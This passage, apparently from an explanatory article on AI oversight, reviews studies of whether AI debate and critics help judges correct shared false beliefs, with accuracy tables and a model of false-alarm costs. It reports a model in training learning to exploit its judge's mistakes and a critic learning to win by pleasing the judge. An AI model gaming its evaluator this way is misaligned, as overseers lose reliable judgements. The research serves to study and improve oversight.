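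After their research, people in both groups were on average more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes become surer of a wrong answer, but their average confidence should fall over many wrong answers.

The conference version of the paper, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), quotes a participant who had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Failing to find a contradiction is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one if the answer were wrong. Many pages about the Monopoly mascot don't mention his eyes, so a rater could read several of them and become more confident in the false belief that he wears a monocle.

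The suggested research questions were also poor. Experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and 55% of those the model had marked as high priority. An overseer who gets a list of things to check from the model under review relies on that model to flag where it may be wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the model was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and both groups saw its answer before they began their research. The experiment therefore can't rule out that the evidence online was misleading or too technical. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people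 who had seen the model's answers. This suggests that at least some of the right answers could be found online, though ten people are too few to show that seeing the model's answer misled the others.

These results contrast with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than the people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data on factual questions and found that people were right more often after short conversations than after long ones. The participants may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and accepted the chatbot's answer otherwise. That strategy corrects a model's mistake only if the person knows the right answer, so it leaves every shared error in place. Recchia and colleagues did not test a debate with several rounds, and they caution that their results are only weak evidence about stronger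 methods.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

Most early debate experiments gave the judge too little information, which is a different problem from a false belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

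Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one randomly chosen side.

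Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about seven points from debate. The paper's headline figures, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, differ from this because they compare debate with the single adviser. The difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

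Mainstream and sceptical judges started with nearly the same accuracy, so a person's general outlook was a poor guide to which claims they would get wrong. The judges' confidence in their first answers is more useful. The table shows how debate affected judges with different levels of confidence. The starting accuracies are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Confidence before the debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Accuracy before and after |
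|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40%) | 62% | 12% | 57%, 77% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50% | 20% | 56%, 67% |
| Strong (70–100%) | 33% | 13% | 70%, 71% |

Debate greatly improved the accuracy of unsure judges but barely changed that of confident ones. It corrected a third of the confident judges who were wrong, but it also misled some of the larger number who were right, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. This is discouraging for shared false memories, which people tend to hold confidently. Still, debate can sometimes overturn a firm belief, at least when the debaters can cite evidence.

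Carro and colleagues had people judge claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, with three short turns each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

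This is the most direct evidence that debate can correct people's false beliefs. But guessing would have given 50%, so debate mostly moved judges from below chance to slightly above it. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

The debates were more useful when several people judged them. A vote weighted by the judges' confidence was right 45.8% of the time before they read a debate and 65.3% of the time after. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Confidence was also more informative after a debate. Of the judges who had read a debate about the claim in question, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. A developer could keep the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking, although about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

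### Models as judges and debaters

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with models as judges. In some tests they gave a judge no prior belief, and in others they told it to hold a false general belief about the subject but to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons.

| Model judge | Accuracy before and after debate, no belief given | Accuracy before and after debate, false belief given |
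|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85%, 90% | 17%, 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85%, 79% | 13%, 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92%, 91% | 4%, 20% |

Two of the three judges with false beliefs became less accurate after hearing both sides. They may have used the debate to find arguments for what they already believed, as people sometimes do. But their false beliefs came from an instruction, so the judges were partly playing a role and might have kept to it out of obedience. A better test would use questions that a model gets wrong without any instruction, such as whether a seahorse emoji exists, which some models believed. All three judges are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

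When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, lone correct judges gave up their answer 19% of the time and lone incorrect judges corrected theirs 26% of the time. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically significant for panels of seven but not for panels of three. Debating before a panel of identical judges therefore offers little protection against a false belief they all share.

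*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. A developer can assign one debater to argue that there is no monocle, even if both debaters believe there is one. This guarantees that the judge will hear an objection, but the debater arguing for the monocle would probably make the better case.

Developers can also use an opponent during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could check the results. When the model answered alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. When a critic argued against its answers, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model solved more problems. But the critic needed limits, because it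 could also learn to win by exploiting the judge. If the judge believed in the monocle, a critic that learned to please it would have an incentive to attack answers that leave the monocle out.

### The cost of false alarms

A critic is useful only if its objections are usually right, or if the judge can tell when they are wrong. Rahman and colleagues' sessions with a single adviser suggest how people respond to objections. When the adviser argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong corrected themselves, but 51% of those who had been right gave up the correct answer. These judges heard only the challenger's side, as they would with a critic whose objections go unanswered.

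These two rates can be used to estimate when criticism does more good than harm. If w is the share of judgements that are wrong, and the critic objects to a share c of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones, then

change in accuracy = w × c × 0.75 − (1 − w) × f × 0.51

A critic that objects to everything has c and f equal to 1. It improves accuracy only if more than 40% of the judgements are wrong, so it would greatly reduce the accuracy of raters who are usually right. Suppose instead that 10% of judgements are wrong, and the critic objects to 60% of those and to 5% of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to about 92%, even though more than 40% of the objections are to correct judgements.

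If the critic shares the judges' false beliefs, it might notice only 5% of their errors but raise just as many false alarms. Accuracy would then fall by about two points. The critic would still raise objections, and some would be correct, so a developer who only counted objections could not tell the two cases apart.

Models can also fail to refute errors in subjects they know. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that language models often struggle to show what is wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they can write a correct one. A critic's score on ordinary questions is therefore a poor predictor of which errors it will catch, so a developer has to test it on errors that the judge and the model are known to share.

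To catch such an error, a challenger needs a reason to doubt an answer that sounds right. It might have learned the subject from different material, or have instructions to look for details people often add because they expect them, such as a tail on Curious George. A cruder way to guarantee an objection is to assign a model to oppose every answer. This is safer if another model defends the answer. Judges with mainstream beliefs abandoned 60% of their correct answers when a single adviser argued against them, but about 13% after a debate.

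The challenger also needs evidence that the judge can inspect. If the challenger merely asserts that the Monopoly man has never worn a monocle, a judge who is sure of remembering one has little reason to agree. A picture from the game, which retrieval can supply, lets the judge see that he has no monocle. A developer could require such evidence for every objection, which would also make false alarms easier to dismiss. But this requirement doesn't help when the challenger shares the judge's false memory, because the challenger then has no objection to raise.
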